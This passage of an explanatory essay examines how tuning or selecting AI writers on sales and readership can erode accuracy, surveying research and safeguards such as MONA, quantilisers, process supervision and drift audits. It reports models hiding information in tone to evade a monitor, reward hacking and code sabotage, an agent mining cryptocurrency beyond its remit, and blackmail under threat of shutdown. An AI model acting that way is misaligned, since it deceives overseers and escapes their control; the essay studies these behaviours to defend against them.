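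With ordinary reinforcement learning that counted only the current reward, the program learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though the rewards had not changed and each program still learned only from the current round.

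Part of the explanation is that the outer loop compares programs after several rounds, when those that cooperated earlier are benefiting from it. But cooperation appeared even when the outer loop stepped in after every round. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a program that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in a good position whenever anyone measures it. The owner who keeps whichever version's latest book sold better is making the same kind of comparison.

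In a second test, a predictor had to forecast two numbers. Deliberately getting one wrong made the other easier to forecast next time. The ordinary training algorithm again produced honest forecasts, but adding the outer loop often led to deliberately wrong ones.

Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, can also expose the incentive without an outer loop. They set it to ignore future rewards, yet in three of five runs the program cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its estimates credited cooperation with good rewards that came from cooperating in the previous round. A similar error could affect a book series if an owner's records credit a style with sales that an earlier book made possible.

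### A simulated news site

The third experiment is closer to publishing. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site on which a small neural network predicts what type of article each visitor will click on and puts that type at the top. Visitors become more interested in whatever type they see there. Those who like it return more often, and the rest gradually leave. The network's accuracy can therefore improve because it has learned more about its visitors, or because its choices have left the site with visitors whose clicks are easier to predict.

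The experiment compared networks trained in the ordinary way with groups of 20 under the outer loop. The outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the visitors' interests faster and further. Among networks with the same accuracy, those under the outer loop had changed their visitors' interests more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Apparently a network must already be fairly accurate before selection can favour it for its effect on visitors.

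The researchers built the drift in visitors' interests into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reused the simulation and found that even recommending articles at random changed the visitors' interests somewhat. When they removed the incentive to exploit those interests, the drift slowed but didn't stop. So a publisher can't conclude that anything was rewarding the change just because its readers have become more extreme.

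No outer loop is necessary when the training itself gives credit for later results. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues in which a Q-learning recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. Its later recommendations, which catered to the polarised users, then succeeded more reliably. This is almost exactly the strategy of the controversial first book.

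Many publishers could build an outer loop without noticing. Suppose a publisher runs 20 versions of its AI writer and tunes each version on the readers of one book at a time, believing that this limits the horizon to one book. Every year it also replaces the four worst-selling versions with copies of the four best. This yearly replacement favours versions whose earlier books left behind a profitable audience. In the tests, large populations and frequent replacement caused the most trouble, and a podcast network would come much closer to those conditions than a book publisher would.

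### What it would take to do this on purpose

None of these programs modelled its effect on its audience. A language model that stirred up the quarrel to sell the sequel would have to predict how readers would react to the quarrel. Current models can probably do that roughly, since El and Zou's simulated shoppers preferred the tuned sales pitches about as often as real people did.

The model would also need some connection between one book and the next. The accuracy-only writer starts each book with a set of papers and its instructions, so it may be unable to tell that it wrote the previous book or that another will follow. Notes saved between books would provide that connection, as would a dashboard showing sales for the whole series. An instruction such as "this is the first of two volumes" might be enough.

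Finally, the model would have to take the sequel's readers into account while writing the first book. Tuning could cause this by crediting the first book with the sales of both. An owner could also do it without tuning, by telling the model to maximise sales over five years. A model that follows instructions well would then have a reason to consider the controversy, although its earlier training might lead it to reject the idea.

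A 2026 post on LessWrong, *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, explains why the first stage of a language model's training doesn't provide such credit. In that stage, the model learns to predict the next word of existing texts. A repetitive passage would make the following words easier to predict, but the model can't improve its score by making the passage repetitive, because people have already written it and the training algorithm treats it as given. The post calls such a model consequence-blind, since it produces text without regard to the text's effects. The model can still imitate a polemicist planning a trilogy if prompted to.

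According to the post, reinforcement learning erodes this blindness because it rewards each action for its contribution to the final result. The blindness should erode more if developers use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and if the tasks are longer and demand general problem-solving. In short tasks, an action's own merits count for more than its later effects. The post concludes that developers will probably build AI systems that seek power. That goes far beyond selling books, but the point about task length applies directly to the two-book example.

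The argument is plausible but untested. By Turner's reasoning, a reward for two-book sales might only strengthen a habit of opening every series with a fight. The post itself predicts some delay, because the first stage of training shapes the model strongly and a helpful, decent character rarely prevents it from scoring well.

### Goals that nobody put there

Some researchers worry that a model may acquire aims even if nobody rewards or requests them. *Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, calls this implicit agency and contrasts it with explicit agency, in which developers wrap a model in software that keeps telling it to continue until the task is done. The planning writer's interest in sales is explicit because its owner asked for it. If an accuracy-only writer began to court readers unprompted, that would be implicit agency.

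LawZero traces implicit agency to both stages of training. A model that learns to imitate human writing also learns to imitate people who want things, and reinforcement learning then pushes it to act more like a coherent agent. As evidence, LawZero cites a December 2025 preprint from Alibaba, whose staff found that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and was using company processors to mine cryptocurrency. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models that controlled a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown.

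These cases make it harder to assume that a system will pursue only the goals its builders intended. But LawZero concedes that the laboratory tests were contrived in places, and that Claude stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. In another example, the researchers had told the models to pursue a goal "at all costs", so only the methods were the models' own. LawZero is also promoting an alternative design, so it has an interest in blaming the basic technology. None of its examples involves a system that cultivated an audience.

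Training a model on one task can also lead to unrequested behaviour in others. In 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. The model then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that this cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other faults. Those faults seem to have come less from the cheating itself than from what the model had learned about its own conduct.

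By analogy, a writer that discovered it could sell sequels by inflating quarrels might become less honest elsewhere, such as in its notes to its owner. This is speculative, because programming tests are very different from book sales. Bad behaviour learned in one task also doesn't always carry over strongly to others. Liang and colleagues' assistant changed much less outside the shopping task.

### The case for habits

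Simple habits are enough to explain the results of the audience experiments described earlier, because no model was rewarded for preparing an audience for later texts. El and Zou's audience judged single texts, the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o rated single replies, and the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found was approved within the same conversation.

The programs in Krueger and colleagues' tests are an even clearer case. The one that learned to cooperate with its future self consisted of a single number, its probability of defecting, so it could not represent a future self. The patience an observer might have seen in its moves came entirely from how the outer loop chose which copies to keep.

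*Two Tales of AI Takeover* raises similar doubts about AI in general. It argues that two well-known accounts of how AI could seize power both assume that trained systems will make plans based on their expected consequences, and that the usual arguments for this assumption are unconvincing.

The habit explanation gets weaker as the owner supplies more of what planning requires. A writer that keeps notes on its series, sees the sales figures and has instructions to maximise them over several years could plan the controversy openly, and its notes might even record the plan. Without a recorded plan, the owner could try a variant of the vault test and tell the writer that the series will end with the current book. Quarrels meant to raise later sales should then stop, whereas habitual ones would probably continue. Krueger and colleagues' one-number program would go on cooperating in the last round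 of the game, because it cannot register that the game is about to end.

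## Ways to protect accuracy while outcomes are measured

A publisher can count its readers without harming its books, but only if it blocks or weakens the ways those counts influence the text. There are several, and most safeguards address only one.

### A gate that checks facts

The most obvious safeguard is to check facts before publication. A person or a program compares every sentence with its source and rejects any draft that contains errors. This would catch a writer that reported a paper's 80% figure as 90%. The owner can then choose among the remaining drafts by expected sales.

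Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch a misleading selection of facts. Suppose researchers have run 20 equally good trials of a food supplement, and 4 found a benefit while 16 found none. A book correctly describes the 4 positive trials and 1 of the others. Every sentence passes the check, but a reader will think the supplement worked in 80% of trials, when the true figure is 20%.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose each draft describes five trials chosen at random, and on average 20% of them are positive. If readers prefer good news and the owner therefore keeps whichever of ten drafts has the most positive trials, the average rises to 45%. With a hundred drafts it rises to 61%, and in both cases the gate would have approved every draft.

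*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, shows a language model learning to slant true statements to get past a monitor. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

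After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model was conveying nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably when the application listed her as Welsh, which meant the model should accept, but said she had very little disposable income when the application listed her as English.

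The monitor may not have caused the model to hide information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

A better gate would check the whole account as well as each sentence. The owner could list every eligible trial before writing starts and require the writer to report the totals in the book. That would fix the supplement example, although the writer could still give the positive trials four pages and the rest one line.

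### Keeping the figures away from the wording

An owner could use readership and citation figures to choose topics, prices and advertising, but never wording. If books about batteries outsell books about solar cells, the owner commissions more books about batteries without changing the writer's prompts or weights. Choosing one of 20 topics conveys up to 4.3 bits of information about readers, none of it about how to phrase a result.

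This rule fails if the topic already contains a conclusion. "How iron supplements restore your energy" assumes that they do, whereas "iron supplements" is neutral. An owner who keeps the best-selling topics could drift towards ones that assume a conclusion without changing the prompt. Fixing a list of neutrally worded topics in advance would prevent that, but it would not stop the owner from favouring subjects in which exciting but unreliable findings are common.

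In the debate over Karnofsky's tool AI, one worry was that an AI asked for a correct answer might phrase it in a way that made it come true, as when a frightening prognosis drives a patient to the outcome it predicts. One proposed remedy was to separate choosing the answer from choosing how to present it. In publishing, one program could turn the papers into a fixed list of findings, each with its degree of certainty, and a second program, the only one that learns from readers, could write the prose.

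The loan summaries show this idea's weakness, since their tone alone conveyed a hidden message. The publisher could also check in the other direction by giving another model the finished chapter without the papers and having it answer questions about the findings. If its answers indicate that most of the supplement trials found a benefit, the presentation has changed the content.

The strictest rule is to record the outcomes and not act on them. Sales figures would go to the accountants and not to anyone who works on the books. This rule is hard to keep because editors hear about sales anyway. An editor who learns that the supplement book sold well may remember it when she next revises the prompt, and sincerely believe she is only improving the style. A publisher that replaces the editor after a year of weak sales is also acting on the figures. A new language model can also bring in outside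 influence if its developer tuned it on user approval.

The owner can reduce these leaks by releasing the figures late and only as a total for the whole catalogue. Requiring a written reason for every change to the prompt would also leave a record for someone else to check.

### Limits on how far the writer may move

An owner who tunes an AI writer on readership can at least limit how much its text changes, usually with a KL penalty like the one Meta used for its ad writer. The hope is that the readership score remains a fair guide to quality as long as the text doesn't change much.

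*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope can fail completely. The paper splits the score *U* into the true value *V* and an error *X*, so that *U* = *V* + *X*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a writer can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more valuable than before.

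A tuned writer can raise its average score with little KL penalty by very rarely writing something bizarre. Suppose that an ordinary draft scores above some large number *t* with probability 1/*t*³. The tuned writer behaves normally except that a share 1/*t* of its drafts score above *t*. Those drafts add at least 1 to the average score, whatever *t* is. The KL distance is about 0.08 if *t* is 100 and only 0.002 if *t* is 10,000. Keeping the better of two ordinary drafts gives a much larger distance, 0.19, so the penalty for one freakish best-seller in 10,000 books would be very small.

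The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, and found that their scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Raw sales are less reassuring because a few titles sell vastly more than the rest.

One remedy is to cap the score, for example by counting all sales above 5,000 copies as 5,000. The cap has to apply to each book, because capping only the average would not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can do harm when the score is the real goal. For instance, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. A cap does less harm for a publisher that mainly wants accurate books, because sales are not its real goal.

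Light tails and a cap won't help much if the errors are related to the true value. Exaggeration, for example, raises sales while lowering accuracy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar relationship explains why quality fell in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Farquhar and colleagues add that KL distance doesn't directly measure how dangerous a change is. Replacing "four of twenty" with "four of five" changes only one word but raises the reported share from 20% to 80%.

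A quantiliser limits selection in another way. Jessica Taylor of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. Instead of publishing the draft with the highest expected sales, the owner picks one at random from the top 10%. No draft is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the owner picked at random from all the drafts, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

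A quantiliser that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of drafts can make any fault at most 10 times as common as it is in ordinary drafts. This limit is useful against rare disasters. If one ordinary draft in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose, at most one published book in 1,000 will. But if 15% of ordinary drafts are slanted, the limit is 150%, so every published book could be slanted. The limit also grows, from 10 times to 100 and then 1,000, if the owner uses each round's winners as the starting point for the next. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

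A quantiliser can also select strongly for high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% of a large pool chooses drafts that average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten drafts.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses soft selection, in which a higher score makes a candidate more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models with 75 candidates. Without selection, the robots completed their tasks safely 43.8% of the time. The better soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, while a very soft one lost most of that gain. No single setting was best on every measure, and the paper calls the mitigation modest.

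*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of unusual answers to mathematics and reasoning problems. The method depends on bad answers looking unusual. A bizarre best-seller would stand out, but a slanted summary of supplement trials would look like any other summary.

### Judging the process

A supervisor can also judge how the work was done and ignore the results. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun call this supervising the process, as opposed to supervising outcomes. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

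The main example is a review of evidence on iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question and searches for papers, then checks whether each study addresses the question, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer discards studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again.

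A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing how many people will read the review. Process supervision also addresses the omission that got past the fact-checking gate. If all 20 supplement trials meet the criteria, leaving out 15 of them violates the procedure, even if the remaining sentences are accurate.

Stuhlmüller and Byun offer arguments and examples but don't test their claims. They admit that in image recognition and language processing, systems built from meaningful parts performed much worse than systems trained as a whole on results. They call outcome-based optimisation an attractor because an owner can almost always improve any one metric by adjusting the parts. The parts then stop doing the jobs they were built for. For example, a risk-of-bias filter tuned on sales might slowly start selecting trials for how exciting they are instead of for their low risk of bias.

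Ought describes a business adviser that proposes only actions a person would approve of, then uses predicted long-term results to choose between those that look about equally good. As a similar compromise, a publisher could use predicted sales to choose between approved drafts. But drafts that look equally good to a supervisor can differ in ways the supervisor missed, and those differences may determine which draft is predicted to sell best.

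### MONA

Checking each step may not be enough if a step can earn a reward later. In the loan experiment, the monitor scored the summary, but the model also got credit for the decision that followed, so it learned to write summaries that would help its next step. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because the reward depends on at least two steps that would not have earned it separately.

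MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts off that credit. The two training rules compare as follows:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer may consider whether a step will be useful much later, but must not base approval on the step's actual results. In a two-book series, an editor could approve the first book because it prepares readers to understand the second. The sequel's sales would never count toward the first book's score, so a needless controversy in the first book would raise its score only if the editor approved of it.

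When the researchers trained the loan model with MONA, using the same rewards as before, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. Swapping the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance but sharply reduced the ordinary model's.

They also had a model write ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them and did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward in training but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

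A third experiment used a simple grid on which a program was meant to push one box into a hole. The program could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's released data and found that the ordinary program cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA program never did. The MONA program behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary one.

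The approval in that experiment was perfect, which no editor's would be. Heath therefore replaced it with approval from models that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs also showed no cheating, but the program did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs had at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. Because the program rarely completed the task, the lack of cheating is weak evidence of how it would behave once it became competent.

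The overseer's approval had to be independent of results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen model decided after reading the summary, and the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. A publisher would make the same mistake if its editor consulted a sales forecast before approving a chapter. Farquhar and colleagues warn that even a prediction market could fail the same way, because traders might notice the hidden information and bet on it without reporting it.

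MONA also can't stop the writer from misleading readers within a single text that is rewarded immediately. If a whole book counts as one step, the writer can create a false impression in chapter one and exploit it in chapter nine, so the steps have to be small enough for a supervisor to judge. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it gives up some performance and developers can still detect most cheating. A publisher that cannot tell which books are slanted has more reason to consider it.

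### Removing credit for changed minds

In 2022 Farquhar and colleagues, a different team with the same first author, proposed a way to keep some credit for later results. Their path-specific objective removes only the part that passes through something the system shouldn't use as a means, such as readers' opinions. It scores an action *a* as

*U*(*a*, *Z*₀)

where *Z*₀ stands for the opinions people would have held if the system had taken some harmless default action instead. In the two-book example, the controversial first book would keep its own 80 readers. It would get credit only for the 100 people who would have bought the sequel if nobody had stirred them up. Its total falls from 230 to 180, and the honest book wins with 200.

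The paper gives the example of a program whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path. Pushing them into the river clears the path and leads to a reward of 10, while walking round earns 1. A program with the path-specific objective walks round, but takes the short path if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, a writer trained this way would have no reason to start a quarrel among battery researchers, but could still benefit from one that somebody else started.

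This change slowed the drift in visitors' interests on the simulated news site. It didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations, and it added less than 15% to the training time. However, the researchers could calculate what the visitors' interests would otherwise have been because they had written the simulation. With real people, researchers generally can't learn this from experiments over several steps without making further assumptions.

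The method also assumes that unintended effects are mostly harmless. If the most interesting material happens to radicalise people, a system will radicalise them even with no incentive to do so. A publisher would also have to decide which opinions the system shouldn't try to change, because almost every sale depends on what a reader thinks. It seems fair to let people know that a book exists, but not to convince them that the supplement works so that they buy the sequel.

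### Scientist AI

A developer could try to build a system that never acquires goals, instead of restraining one that might. Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed as a research tool and a check on other AI systems, is based on this idea. LawZero is developing it. Its core component is a Predictor that estimates whether statements are true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal case. The Predictor *Q* should approximate

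*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

which is the probability that statement *y* is true, given the context *x* and a fixed collection of data *D*. Before training, other software labels most sources as claims. A paper that reports a benefit from the supplement enters the data as "these researchers claimed a benefit", while "the supplement has a benefit" remains a separate statement whose truth is unknown. The Predictor can then learn that people exaggerate without learning to exaggerate itself.

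Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing that happens after the Predictor's answers are released may change its weights or influence the choice of its successors. The second half of this condition is demanding, because a publisher that never tunes its writer would still break it by dropping the versions that sell badly.

The safety argument is that a dangerous Predictor would have to be wrong about many questions in a coordinated way. Few possible Predictors are like this, and training that ignores consequences isn't particularly likely to produce one. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting one is small under their assumptions.

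The paper specifies what the labelling software must achieve but doesn't provide a working version. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it holds only relative to what the data support. If the supplement's manufacturer had kept most of the failed trials out of the literature, the Predictor might be misled too. *Goals Without Authors* leaves it to LawZero's next blog post to address how the design works and whether it holds up in practice.

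Old objections to machines that only answer questions also apply to Scientist AI. One is Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky that a tool is about as hard to specify safely as an agent. Another is that giving an answer can make it true. Bengio and colleagues respond by not rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which presents itself as complementary to the project, suggests that part of the problem moves to the software around the Predictor, which has to choose between answers when several would each come true once announced. The paper describes a requirement that this choice follow auditable criteria written in advance.

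A Predictor gives probabilities, so a publisher would need other software to turn them into a book. Choosing that software by its sales could recreate the feedback loop between readership and writing, even though the Predictor itself remains honest.

### What the safeguards cost

The earlier formula for choosing a draft gives a rough estimate of the readership a publisher would give up. Suppose the publisher has ten drafts whose expected readership follows a bell curve, readership and accuracy have a covariance of −0.2, and the fact-checking gate rejects five drafts for reasons unrelated to readership. The table gives the effects on readership and accuracy in standard deviations.

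| How the publisher chooses | Gain in readership | Effect of the choice on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular of ten drafts | 1.54 | −0.31 |
| The most popular of the five that pass the gate | 1.16 | −0.23, plus any benefit from the gate |
| One at random from the five most popular | 0.74 | −0.15 |
| One at random from all ten | 0 | 0 |

Choosing at random among the popular drafts halves the loss of accuracy, but it also halves the gain in readers, so the trade-off is no better than choosing less often. The gate can do better because it removes inaccurate drafts directly. Random choice becomes more attractive if the very highest scores are especially misleading, which this simple model leaves out.

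It is harder to estimate how many sales a standard deviation is worth. Meta's click-tuned model raised the click rate by 6.7%, and the tuned models in El and Zou's experiments won between 50% and 57.5% of their contests. If books behaved like ads, a publisher that refused to tune on outcomes might lose a few percent of its clicks. The loss from using MONA is harder to predict, because it depends on how often a strategy that no editor understands would have been a good one. The main cost of process supervision is paying someone to design and check the steps.

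A competitor that skips the safeguards therefore probably gains an advantage, at least at first, especially where advertising pays for the books. Buyers who want accuracy might pay more for a book written under the safeguards, but they can't tell from the book whether the publisher has kept its promises, so someone outside the publisher has to be able to check.

### Detecting drift from outside

An outsider could run a drift audit, which compares an old version of the writer with a new one on the same sets of papers. Each version would write several drafts from each set, since its output varies. Experts would then grade the drafts without knowing which version wrote them.

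To find errors, the experts could follow FutureHouse's method and check whether each statement agrees with its source. To check certainty, they could rate how confidently each paper and the book state the same result, then record the difference. This would reveal when a new version changes "may reduce fatigue" to "reduces fatigue", even if a lenient fact-checker accepted the sentence.

Omissions need more preparation. Before seeing any drafts, the experts would list the findings that a fair account ought to mention. They could then calculate

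omission gap = share of positive findings reported − share of null findings reported

where a null finding is one that showed no effect. The supplement book reported 4 of 4 positive trials and 1 of 16 null ones, a gap of 94 percentage points. A random choice of five trials would produce that mix only about once in 970 tries. There might still be an innocent explanation in a real case, for example if the positive trials were much larger. A gap that grows from one version to the next on identical papers is harder to explain away.

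Auditors can also adapt the test that exposed the loan model. They would give the writer two versions of a paper that differ only in the result, one reporting a benefit and the other none. A fair writer should give both about the same space and prominence. The test would reveal a preference for good news even when every statement is correct.

With about 290 null findings for each version, the experts auditing omissions would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of null findings reported, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the findings came from the same few drafts, because this calculation assumes the findings are independent.

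The publisher could tune the AI writer to pass a test it already knows, so the auditors should keep the papers secret and replace some of them regularly. Secrecy may not be enough, because Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI models are becoming able to tell when they are being tested. Mixing audit requests with ordinary commissions would make the audits harder to recognise. The auditors also need the old version of the writer, which the publisher may have deleted. A large buyer could require the publisher, as a condition of purchase, to deposit a frozen copy of each version with a third party.

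A test on a fixed set of papers can't show whether sales have changed which subjects and papers the writer chooses, because the auditors have already chosen them. The auditors should therefore also offer both versions a large pool of papers and compare what each version picks.

Finally, drift alone doesn't show that sales caused it. The new version may run on a different language model that writes more boldly for unrelated reasons. To find out, the auditors would need a third version that uses the new model but has never been selected or tuned on outcomes. If that version has drifted just as far, sales probably didn't cause the drift.
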